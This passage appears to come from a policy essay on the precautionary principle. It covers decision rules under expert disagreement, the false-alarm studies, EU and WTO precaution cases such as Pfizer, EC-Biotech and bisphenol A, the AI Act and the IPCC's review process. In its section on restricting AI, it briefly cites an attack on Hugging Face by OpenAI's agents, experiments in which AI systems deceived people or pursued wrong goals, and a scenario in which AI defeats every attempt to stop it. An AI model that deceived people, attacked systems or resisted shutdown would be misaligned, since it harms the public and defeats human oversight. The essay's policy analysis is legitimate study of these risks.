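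Under Peterson's *ecumenical principle*, officials should consider all expert views, not only those of the most prominent experts. They must believe a claim if every expert believes it, may believe it if some do, and must not believe it if none do. Peterson avoids averaging probabilities because the result can look more precise than the evidence. If one expert puts the chance that a treatment works at 30% and another at 90%, the average of 60% hides their disagreement.

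One published critic supports the principle but objects that when experts disagree, Peterson's rules allow an official to side with the famous ones and ignore the rest, which the principle was supposed to prevent. The critic would have the official keep every expert's probability. For the treatment, the official would keep both 30% and 90%, without assuming that the evidence favors a number in between.

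For AI, the official might keep both estimates, 0.38% and 3%. If *L* is 2,000, the measure from the earlier example is worthwhile on either estimate, so she can act. If *L* is 1,000, it is worthwhile at 3% but not at 0.38%, and she needs a further rule. A cautious rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. At the 3% estimate, which is the worst case, the expected loss is 30 without the measure and 25 with it, including its cost, so she should act. Unlike strict maximin, this rule counts making a catastrophe less likely as a benefit, and it may be closer to what Tokson has in mind.

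However, this rule gives the most worried expert great power, because nobody else's estimate affects the result. An expert who expects the measure to backfire can have the same power. If one expert accepts the 3% estimate but thinks the measure would increase the danger by a tenth, the worst expected loss with the measure becomes 34 and the official should not act. So she still has to decide who counts as an expert, and people on both sides would try to influence her choice.

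### Objections to precaution

Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. If officials must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, they must also guard against the risks that regulation creates. Nuclear power illustrates the problem. The OECD's *The PP as a regulatory approach* describes how opponents of nuclear power in the early 1990s invoked precaution against accidents and nuclear waste, and asks whether, given what people now know about climate change, the precautionary choice might be to keep the reactors.

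The usual reply is that few people defend a principle this strong. Most versions cover only severe threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, note that by 2021 Sunstein himself accepted a role for precaution. This reply works for modest AI measures such as safety tests before release, because it is hard to see how a test could lead to a disaster comparable to extinction. It works less well for a worldwide halt lasting decades, which could lead to many deaths if AI would have cured diseases. A government strong enough to enforce the halt might also abuse its power.

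A different problem arises when a possible loss is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify action. If *L* is a trillion and the other figures stay the same, the threshold is one in 200 billion. Almost any story about the end of the world would then justify action. Officials could ignore all risks below some cutoff, but if they ignored 1,000 independent risks of one in 10,000, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one happening. Requiring a credible mechanism is better, though experts can also disagree about whether a mechanism is credible.

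This objection is weak against the AI estimates as they stand, because 0.38% is about one in 260 and governments regulate much smaller risks. It is somewhat stronger if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that forecasters tend to inflate tiny probabilities. It also defeats the argument that probabilities don't matter because extinction would be infinitely bad. A restriction has some tiny chance of causing extinction too, so that argument would count equally against the restriction.

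The statistician Nassim Taleb and colleagues propose a stricter rule. They reserve precaution for "ruin", a loss from which nobody can recover, and want society to avoid any action that could cause it. They have a point that small risks add up when repeated. A 1% risk of ruin may look tolerable once, but someone who takes it 100 times has only a 37% chance of surviving. AI developers may take such a risk again with each more powerful system, so a threshold that looks reasonable for one release could be too lenient for a policy that covers many. But nobody can rule out ruin entirely, so Taleb's rule also needs a test of which possibilities are credible.

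Supporters of the *proactionary* approach, such as the sociologist Steve Fuller, complain that precaution makes people overlook what they lose by not innovating, such as a drug that is never invented. In the formula, these lost benefits belong in *C*. If the measure costs 1 to carry out and delays benefits worth 4, *C* is 5 and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. The AI experts' 3% still justifies the measure. If the delayed benefits are worth 6, the threshold is 3.5% and neither group's estimate justifies it. This is a strong objection to long delays in AI development, and anyone who proposes such a delay should estimate how much people would lose by waiting for the benefits.

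Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar reply that people may take risks with their own lives but not impose them on others without consent. They compare playing Russian roulette alone with aiming the gun at someone else, which is wrong however small the chance of a shot. Coxon made a similar complaint about private companies gambling with everyone's lives. But patients who wait longer for a cure have not consented to the delay either. Some philosophers think governments have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to provide benefits. If they are right, governments could give the patients' losses less weight, but could not ignore them.

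President Trump's argument about China concerns *r*, the share of the danger that a precaution removes. Suppose a national rule would cut the danger from AI by 20% if every developer in the world obeyed it, but the developers it covers account for only half the danger. Then *r* is at most 0.1, and the threshold in the basic example doubles to 1%. If less careful foreign rivals take the lead as a result, *r* could fall below zero.

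This is probably the most serious objection to one country pausing alone, but it does not apply equally to all measures. Better protection against theft of AI models may reduce the danger without slowing anyone down, and a pause that begins only when other countries join avoids the problem in principle. How much rivals would speed up is also an empirical question, and "they will not stop" should not be accepted as an answer without evidence.

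### Four false alarms among 88

If officials have often acted on warnings that proved false, that would be a reason to demand more evidence next time. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a review of this question. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called overregulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if the authorities had regulated the activity and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67%, that it did not pose the suspected risk. Four cases qualified:

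- *Southern corn leaf blight.* In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease to ruin the harvest again.
- *Swine flu.* The 1976 vaccination program cost the federal government over $100 million and led to more than 4,100 lawsuits. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million others.
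- *Saccharin.* In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on products containing this sweetener after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism did not apply to humans.
- *Food irradiation.* US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers.

Of the other 84 cases, Hansen and Tickner classified 28 as real risks and 32 as undecided. In 11, the government had never regulated the activity. In seven, critics had defined the risk too narrowly, for example by considering only one kind of cancer. The remaining six were trade-offs in which reducing one risk could increase another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent precaution where it is warranted.

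But four out of 88 is not the rate at which precaution goes wrong, and it reflects the critics' accuracy more than the regulators'. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics such as Aaron Wildavsky and Steven Milloy, who were looking for examples of needless alarm. They may include weak examples, which lowers the share of genuine false alarms. They also miss cases that left no trace, such as a useful product that a company abandoned because of a mistaken rule.

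The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless. Without the undecided cases, four of the remaining 32 were false alarms, or one in eight. That share still depends on which risks are labeled real. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticized the earlier study behind the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), for calling highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For instance, Cox says the study treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as if they were true values. Even a real risk may not justify the regulation. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, but that does not show how much it was worth spending to stop it.

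Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Their definition also excludes harm from alarms that never led to regulation. Fears about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced vaccination in Britain, but the case does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

Allan Mazur chose his sample differently and found a much higher proportion of false alarms. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 and found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings from normal research at recognized scientific institutions were more often true than those from government officials or citizen groups, and the amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true. These results do not contradict the European review, because Mazur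 asked whether warnings were true, while Hansen and Tickner asked whether regulation had been mistaken. Neither study covers anything much like extinction from AI, so neither provides a probability for that warning. They do suggest that an official should not assume as a general rule that such alarms are usually false, or that they almost never are.

Hansen and Tickner also suggest that overregulation may do less lasting damage than missed warnings because people can notice it quickly. Swine flu fits this explanation, but food irradiation does not, because US regulators did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. Other ways of making food safe, such as better factory hygiene, probably limited the damage.

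### Why reversible measures need less evidence

An official can reasonably take a measure on weaker evidence if it can be undone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more later, keeping options open has a value of its own, now usually called *quasi-option value*. For example, leaving a rainforest standing for another year keeps both choices open, because it can still be cut down later but cannot be put back once it is gone.

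A new example shows how much this can lower the threshold. Suppose a permanent ban costs 10, cuts the danger by half and *L* is 1,000. The formula gives a threshold of 2%. Now suppose that the chance of catastrophe is either 6% or zero, and that a one-year restriction costing 1 would reveal which, without any catastrophe in the meantime. If the danger is real, the ban that follows brings a net benefit of 20. If it isn't, officials lift the restriction and have lost only 1. The restriction is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the danger is real, which corresponds to an overall probability of catastrophe of 0.3%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would therefore justify the one-year restriction, but not an immediate permanent ban.

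That result depends on officials learning something during the year. If the year has only a 50% chance of revealing the truth, and officials lift the restriction whenever it doesn't, the threshold rises to 0.6% and the two groups of forecasters disagree again. A pause in AI development therefore needs a research plan, or at least some observation that would change the decision. The economist Alan Randall similarly argues that, in general, the more evidence a measure is likely to produce, the less evidence officials should require before taking it.

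Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Banning nitrites might have replaced the cancer risk with a risk of botulism. In 1978 the U.S. Department of Agriculture instead ordered bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical to block the harmful reaction. It tested the bacon in three phases and gave plants that failed a chance to correct their methods. Within a year, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the compounds. Producers of cured meat eventually cut residual nitrite to a fifth of its earlier level without losing the protection against botulism.

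Alexander's proposal to stockpile the swine flu vaccine was similar, since officials could stop buying vaccine but could not undo vaccinations.

For AI, a comparable approach would let developers release a system to a small group of users, watch for specified problems and then widen access. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is much harder to reverse because other people can copy them. Officials could reasonably demand more evidence of safety before publication than before a limited release. But restrictions can be hard to reverse too. A company that has to pause development may lose its staff or its lead, and an agency may want to keep its new powers. Making restrictions expire unless officials renew them would help keep the agency in check, but it would not help the company recover its lead.

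### What an outsider can inspect

No rule removes the need to trust experts, but the rules differ in what they leave for other people to check:

| Rule | What an outsider can inspect | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The arithmetic, the budget for the measure and the value placed on the loss | The probability of the loss and how far the measure reduces it |
| Maximin with Gardiner's conditions | The options, their worst outcomes and whose gains officials are willing to give up | Whether the worst outcomes are credible |
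| Minimax regret | The options and the size of each loss | Whether each expert opinion deserves a place in the table |
| Steel's proportionality | The safety target, the evidence required and whether officials apply the same standard to the risks of the measure | Whether the evidence meets that standard |
| Peterson's ecumenical principle | Which experts officials consulted and what each of them believes | Whether those experts are competent |
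| Staged measures | The review date, the conditions for tightening or lifting the measure and its cost so far | Whether those conditions track the danger |

Outsiders can inspect these things only if officials write them down. Estimates of how far a measure would reduce the danger are especially hard to check when nobody has specified the measure, so an official could not take *r* for a particular AI law from the 2025 Delphi study. She would have to give the experts the text of the law and ask them to estimate the danger with and without it.

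## What courts and trade tribunals require of a precautionary measure

European officials who restrict a product usually have to write down their reasons, because a company or a foreign government can challenge the restriction in court or before a trade tribunal. Most judges lack the expertise to settle which toxicologist is right, so they ask whether the officials obtained a scientific assessment, explained what they concluded from it and chose a measure that fits their aim.

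### The European Commission's six tests

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out when and how the EU's executive would act on uncertain evidence. The Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as a pretext to protect their own producers from imports. The document is guidance rather than law, but EU judges have since adopted much of it.

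Officials must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can, noting the uncertainty at each stage. They may invoke precaution if the data are too limited, inconclusive or imprecise to determine the risk. They may then decide to do nothing, or only to fund research. They should also take account of a scientific minority, provided others recognize its "credibility and reputation". The Commission does not say who must recognize them, so an official facing two camps of AI researchers would get little help.

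If officials do act, the measure should meet six tests:

- *Proportionality.* The measure should fit the level of protection the government has chosen, and should not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider milder alternatives, though a ban is sometimes the only adequate response.
- *Non-discrimination.* Officials should treat comparable situations alike, wherever a product comes from.
- *Consistency.* The measure should resemble those already in force in similar areas where the science is complete.
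- *Costs and benefits.* Officials should compare acting with not acting, in both the short and the long term. They should consider whether the measure would work and whether the public would accept it, and give health more weight than money.
- *Review.* The measure should last only while the evidence remains incomplete and the risk is too high to impose on society.
- *Responsibility for evidence.* Officials should be able to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. Where a product needs approval before sale, that is the company. Elsewhere they may put the burden on the producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule.

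The first test constrains governments less than it seems to, because it compares the measure with a level of protection that the government itself chooses. The European Commission calls that choice "an eminently political responsibility". A government that tolerates very little risk can therefore justify much harsher measures than one that tolerates more. Steel's version of proportionality would also make officials apply the same standard of evidence to the dangers of the measure as to the dangers it is meant to prevent. The Commission's consistency test has a little of the same effect, since a government that accepts a certain risk from one chemical needs a reason to ban another that seems no worse.

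The review test also has a gap, because the Commission ties how long a measure lasts to scientific progress and sets no fixed date. A provisional ban could therefore last indefinitely if nobody does the research. But the Commission says that tight budgets and other political priorities do not excuse long delays.

### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

For many years farmers gave animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. From the 1970s on, scientists warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. It belongs to the streptogramins, a family that also includes medicines for humans.

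Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in 1998, relying mainly on a report from its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins, the class of antibiotics that includes virginiamycin. It worried that doctors would need these drugs later and find that they no longer worked.

The Commission asked its scientific committee on animal nutrition for an opinion, and on July 10, 1998, the committee answered that virginiamycin posed no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark" and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people before a full risk assessment. About a week later, Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats with new evidence of such transfer, and the committee replied only that the experiment contained nothing new. In December,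 the Council of member-state ministers banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed anyway. European Voice (1999) predicted that the ban would cost the industry about €180 million a year in revenue.

Pfizer asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban, arguing that the Council had pursued zero risk and put politics before science. The court rejected the claim on September 11, 2002. Segnana (2002) reconstructs its reasoning in *The Precautionary Principle*.

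The court first held that there had to be some probability of harm, and that scientists had to have assessed it as thoroughly as the circumstances allowed. The Council could not rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on conjecture that nobody had scientifically verified. But it did not have to prove that the danger was real, or how serious it would be, since precaution would be pointless if officials had to wait for the harm.

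The court then explained that the Council could depart from its own committee's opinion because the committee's role was advisory. Its members had scientific legitimacy but were not democratically accountable and bore no political responsibility for the decision. If ministers disagreed with the committee, however, they had to give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with" the opinion they were rejecting.

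The Council met this standard partly because it had used much of the committee's own analysis. The two bodies largely agreed about what scientists knew. Before supporting a ban, the committee wanted to know how much resistance passed to people. The Council was unwilling to wait because resistance is almost irreversible once it spreads. They disagreed about inductive risk, or how much evidence to require given the consequences of being wrong, more than about the science, and the committee had no special authority to settle that question. The court also accepted that ministers could protect drugs that doctors did not yet use often, and patients with weak immune systems, who were the main people at risk.

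Judges who defer to ministers in this way may let them choose whichever studies suit them. The duty to give reasons is supposed to prevent that, but the court did not enforce its procedural rules very strictly. It found that the committee's brief comment on the rat experiment was not a proper scientific opinion. A second committee had discussed the experiment, but that committee was not independent and did not publish its analysis. The Council should therefore normally have asked for another opinion, but the court excused it because the ministers were already well informed.

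In a parallel case about the antibiotic bacitracin zinc, the Council had not asked for an opinion on that drug. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), evidence on related antibiotics was enough. This seems defensible for drugs that work in similar ways, but it shows that officials can sometimes skip the step the court called essential.

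Courts can also use the precautionary principle against officials who are too lenient. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats the principle as a limit on the EU institutions' discretion. In 2007 an EU court annulled the Commission's approval of paraquat, a weed killer, after Sweden challenged it.

### Article 5.7 and the modified crops

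Governments can challenge one another's precautions at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health generally requires a government to base such measures on a scientific risk assessment. Article 5.7 of the agreement allows provisional measures without one. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, list four conditions, all of which the government must meet:

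1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information available.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

Under the last two conditions, a government that adopts a provisional measure also commits to doing research. Lang (2008) pointed out that it was not entirely clear what happens if a government meets the first two conditions and then neglects the others.

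In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops. They also objected to bans by several member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Greece, on modified products the EU had already approved. The EU denied any general halt in approvals. A WTO panel took three years to decide the case and produced a report of more than 1,000 pages.

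A WTO panel found that the EU had applied an undeclared moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). It condemned the resulting "undue delay", and found such delays in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. The panel gave more weight to the reasons for a delay than to its length. It was not convinced that the delay to an application for a modified potato was undue, even though the application had been pending for more than seven years.

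The EU justified the moratorium by saying that the science was evolving and that its existing approval law seemed inadequate. The panel replied that officials could have approved crops with extra conditions while they waited for new labeling and tracing rules, and that incomplete science did not prevent them from deciding on an application. So the panel faulted the EU for leaving applicants without an answer, which is a narrower criticism than saying it was too cautious.

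The national bans failed for a different reason. Scientists at the European level had already assessed the products and reached favorable conclusions, and the panel held that the bans were not based on those assessments. It also held that Article 5.7 did not justify the bans, because there had evidently been enough evidence to make an assessment. The EU argued that sufficiency should depend on what a legislature needs to know, given how much protection it wants. The panel disagreed, holding that an assessment that meets the agreement's definition still counts even if one government finds it too imprecise.

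Oliva and Zarrilli worried that one country's completed assessment might prevent every other country from using Article 5.7. In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body eased that worry somewhat in a dispute over hormones in beef, by accepting that new findings can make evidence insufficient again if they cast doubt on earlier conclusions.

Under WTO law, a government can rely on dissenting scientists, but the panel required their views to form part of a risk assessment. The EU had not identified any such dissent in the assessments at issue or explained why it would justify the bans. Like the judges in the Pfizer case, the panel wanted officials to show how the scientists' doubts led to the measure.

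In the WTO report *European Communities* (2006), the panel did not decide whether genetically modified crops are safe, how much protection Europeans should have, or whether the EU was entitled to require approval before sale. It also declined to say whether precaution is a general principle of international law, writing that prudence "suggests that we not attempt to resolve this complex issue".

The EU did not appeal, but the ruling changed few minds. In December 2006, a month after the WTO adopted the report, a large majority of member states voted to let Austria keep its ban on two approved varieties of corn. In 2010, the EU counted 34 authorizations since the panel's creation, while the United States complained that there had been none since August (WTO, 2010). Most EU authorizations allow companies to import a crop for food or animal feed, not to grow it.

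Dr Waigmann of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) told the British Parliament's Science and Technology Committee that votes on genetically modified organisms typically produce no qualified majority, the large majority that EU rules require. The decision then passes through several more stages.

The complaining countries had won a ruling on procedure and evidence, which could oblige the EU to answer applications. But many Europeans objected to the crops for reasons the panel was not considering, such as distrust of seed companies or a dislike of altering food in this way. Because trade law required scientific grounds, governments that shared these objections had to present them as doubts about safety. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that member states could ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and more than half of them did. This was probably more honest than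 another round of disputed safety claims, though it did not help farmers who wanted to grow the crops.

### Bisphenol A and a thousandfold disagreement

Bisphenol A is a chemical used in some hard plastics and in the linings of food cans. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary safe intake limit of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day. EFSA's *Bisphenol A in food is a health risk* explains that the limit was temporary because the evidence on toxic effects had gaps.

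In April 2023 EFSA replaced that limit with one of 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower. According to Science Media Centre Spain (2023), the scientists who reassessed the chemical considered 800 new studies. Their draft limit was a fifth of the final one. EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* estimated that people's intake from food was roughly 20 to 200 nanograms, or 100 to 1,000 times the new limit, and called this a concern for all age groups.

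The new limit depended largely on experiments in which bisphenol A increased the number of certain immune cells in mice. The European Medicines Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment objected that nobody had shown this increase leads to disease. The German institute proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher than EFSA's but still 20 times lower than the old one. On EFSA's rough figures, most people's intake would be within that limit.

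EU law requires EFSA and a body that disagrees with it to resolve the difference or publish a joint document explaining it. In this case they could not resolve it, so they published a joint document, which let outsiders see that much of the dispute was about whether a change in cells should count as harm, or as an early sign of it. The agencies that disagreed about glyphosate never had to produce one.

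In December 2024 the Commission in practice sided with EFSA and banned bisphenol A in materials that touch food. The transition period was 18 months for most products and three years for some. The few exemptions covered uses without a ready substitute, so they do not look like a compromise between the two limits.

The Commission could have tightened the rules on bisphenol A without deciding whether EFSA's new limit or the German one was right, because the old rules allowed intakes above both. According to the Food Packaging Forum (2023), those rules let up to 0.05 milligrams of bisphenol A pass from packaging into each kilogram of food. A 60-kilogram adult who ate a kilogram of food containing that much each day would take in about 833 nanograms per kilogram of body weight daily. That is over 4,000 times EFSA's limit and about four times the German one.

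The Commission did have to choose between the two limits to justify a ban. If packaging were the only source of exposure, the German limit would permit 12 micrograms per kilogram of food, about a quarter of the old allowance. EFSA's would permit 12 nanograms, which would rule out almost any use of the chemical in packaging. The Commission's proportionality test favors milder measures that give the same protection, so an official who accepted the German figure would have had to explain why a stricter allowance was not enough, while one who accepted EFSA's could reasonably argue that only a ban would give enough protection. The published disagreement did not prevent the ban, but it gave anyone who wanted to challenge the ban a specific point to dispute.

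### What the tests would ask of a restriction on AI

None of these rules was written for AI. The WTO agreement covers food, animals and plants, and the Communication deals with the environment and health. But Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, observes that EU law does not limit in advance which technologies may call for precaution, so European judges might well apply similar tests to AI.

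If the EU banned the training of AI models above a certain size for one year and a developer sued, the EU's lawyers would first have to show that the danger was more than conjecture. They could point to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and to experiments in which AI systems have deceived people or pursued the wrong goal. This evidence supports some of the steps in a warning about loss of control. The later steps, in which AI systems defeat every attempt to stop them and kill everyone, are supported only by argument.

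The antibiotic case was easier in this respect. Scientists had seen resistant bacteria around the world and studied their transfer, and mainly lacked a measure of how much transfer occurred. A court that asks for evidence scientists can check might therefore accept a ban meant to prevent devastating cyberattacks more readily than an identically worded ban meant to prevent extinction. That result would seem odd to anyone who thinks extinction is the better reason for a ban.

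Surveys of AI experts would help the lawyers only a little, because a median estimate without reasoning is not the kind of scientific assessment the court required in 2002. Ministers could still impose the ban against an official panel's advice if they answered the panel's arguments in the same detail.

The other tests would expose weaknesses in the ban's design. Officials would have to explain why safety testing or better protection against theft would not be enough. If they set the size limit just above the largest European model, American developers would have good grounds to complain of discrimination. The tests on costs and review would also require an estimate of the lost benefits and a research plan, which any pause needs. Developers hold much of the relevant evidence, so officials would probably make them produce it, and someone else would have to check it.

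The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already contains some of these mechanisms. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but lets the developer argue otherwise. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Independent experts can alert the Commission to a danger. If the Commission's own evaluation then raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The standard of evidence looks close to the one in the Pfizer case, since a concern can be substantiated before anyone has proved the harm. The Commission can change the computing threshold and must review the Act periodically.

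Amodio finds a contradiction in the Act, which describes AI as unpredictable yet relies on risk categories, conformity assessments and standards largely written by industry, all of which assume that the risks can be known and controlled. The criticism is fair for dangers nobody has foreseen. But the contrast with environmental law can be overstated, because environmental officials also rely on categories and numerical limits, and companies supply many of the studies they use.

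California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025 after the failure of SB 1047, requires large developers to provide evidence but restricts them little. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A single incident is catastrophic under the law if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Developers do not have to prove that a model is safe, and the law gives officials no procedure for blocking its release.

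Neither law would support the one-year ban. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could take a dangerous model off sale but would need new legislation to stop a company from training it.

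## How scientific assessment panels gain and lose authority

Governments usually need a scientific assessment before they can defend a precaution in court, and ministers don't have time to read thousands of studies. An assessment panel reads the studies and states what they jointly support. Outsiders judge a panel largely by who its members are, who could criticize its drafts and how it responded to the criticism.

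### How the IPCC turns studies into a statement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has 195 member governments but does no research of its own. Governments and observer organizations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected bureau chooses the authors from among them. For the first volume of the latest assessment, published in 2021, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications.

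Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. According to a fact sheet from the IPCC (2024), the authors write a reply to each comment, and the IPCC later publishes the replies. The 2021 volume received about 78,000 comments. Few outsiders will read the replies, but a critic who feels ignored can point to the exact reply and ask other experts whether it was adequate. If significant scientific differences remain, rules published by the IPCC (2024) require the review editors, who do not write the chapter, to make sure an annex describes them.

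The authors also grade their confidence by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combining the two into one of five levels. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. Sencer called a swine flu pandemic a "strong possibility". If its chance was 2 to 20%, this scale would have required him to call it "unlikely".

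Fixed terms let outsiders follow how a panel's judgment changes over time. The IPCC considered it "likely" in 2001 that people had caused most of the recent warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. But readers may not understand the terms as the panel intends. In a 2009 experiment by David Budescu and colleagues, people who read IPCC sentences containing "very likely" tended to think of probabilities well below the intended minimum of 90%. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

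### What government approval gains and costs

Governments accept the long chapters of an IPCC report as a whole. An IPCC fact sheet (2024) defines acceptance as agreeing that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. But governments approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a meeting with the authors. *IPCC AR6 made easy*, from Climate Service Center Germany, explains that delegates can propose changes, but the authors decide whether a change is scientifically correct.

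A government that has approved a sentence in an assessment report cannot easily dismiss it at the next climate negotiation as the opinion of foreign scientists. Approval greatly increases the sentence's accepted legitimacy, especially among oil exporters and other governments that would prefer a different conclusion.

The process also gives those governments influence over the wording. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over how to describe the human influence on climate. The authors had proposed "appreciable", and the meeting settled on "discernible". Authors can veto false statements in the summary, but they can't stop governments from removing true ones. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the grouping might have affected who would have to pay for cuts. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people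 read.

Scientists can leave out important dangers even when governments don't intervene. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. These figures excluded rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets, which the panel did not understand well enough to estimate. The summary noted this, but many readers took 59 centimeters as the worst case. In 2013 the top of the range rose to 82 centimeters, partly because the IPCC now included some of those changes. A panel that reports only what its members can agree on may understate the uncertain but severe harms that precaution is meant to address.

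### The emails and the glaciers

In November 2009, shortly before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than 1,000 stolen emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. Several of the unit's scientists had written for the IPCC. In one email from 2004, the unit's director, Phil Jones, promised to keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". The published report discussed both papers. An inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former British civil servant, did not doubt the scientists' rigor and honesty, but found that they had consistently failed to be properly open, particularly when asked for data.

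A chapter of a 2007 IPCC report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, or perhaps sooner. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of meters thick and could not melt that fast. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article based on an interview. Reviewers had questioned the passage in draft, but it stayed in. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010.

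The 2035 date was in a long chapter on the effects of climate change on Asia, not in the summary that governments approved line by line. Few glacier specialists had checked the chapter. The IPCC's review rules were sound in this case, but the authors and review editors had not followed them properly.

On March 10, 2010, the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC, according to the InterAcademy Partnership. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) notes that the academies examined how the IPCC works, not its conclusions about the climate. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) judged the process successful overall but found serious weaknesses. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy, and its authors had expressed high confidence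 in some vague statements with little evidence. The academies also wanted review editors to make sure that authors dealt with comments and reflected genuine controversies.

The IPCC adopted many of the recommendations. It created an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. In November 2011 it revised its rules on review and on approving summaries (IPCC, 2011). The academies had also proposed that a chair serve for only one assessment, but Pachauri, who had been chair since 2002, stayed until 2015.

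Surveys differ on how much the episode reduced trust in scientists. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the share of Americans who believed global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010. Trust in scientists on the subject also fell, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. But Jon Krosnick of Stanford University found no loss of trust in environmental scientists. In his surveys, 68% of Americans trusted them at least moderately in 2008, 70% in 2009 and 71% in June 2010. Only 9% knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

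The two teams asked different questions at different times, and the recession and a cold winter may have affected the answers in January. By June, belief in global warming had recovered to 61% in the surveys by Leiserowitz's team. The emails probably did some damage among people already inclined to doubt the scientists, but part of it was temporary. The recovery began before the InterAcademy Council reported at the end of August, so the reforms cannot have caused it. A better reason to value the reforms is that they may have made later errors less likely.

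### Acting on ozone before anyone had explained the hole

Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, with much less than the near certainty that the IPCC's first three decades may suggest they need. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could rise into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone. The mechanism was plausible, but estimates of the eventual damage rose and fell for the next ten years.

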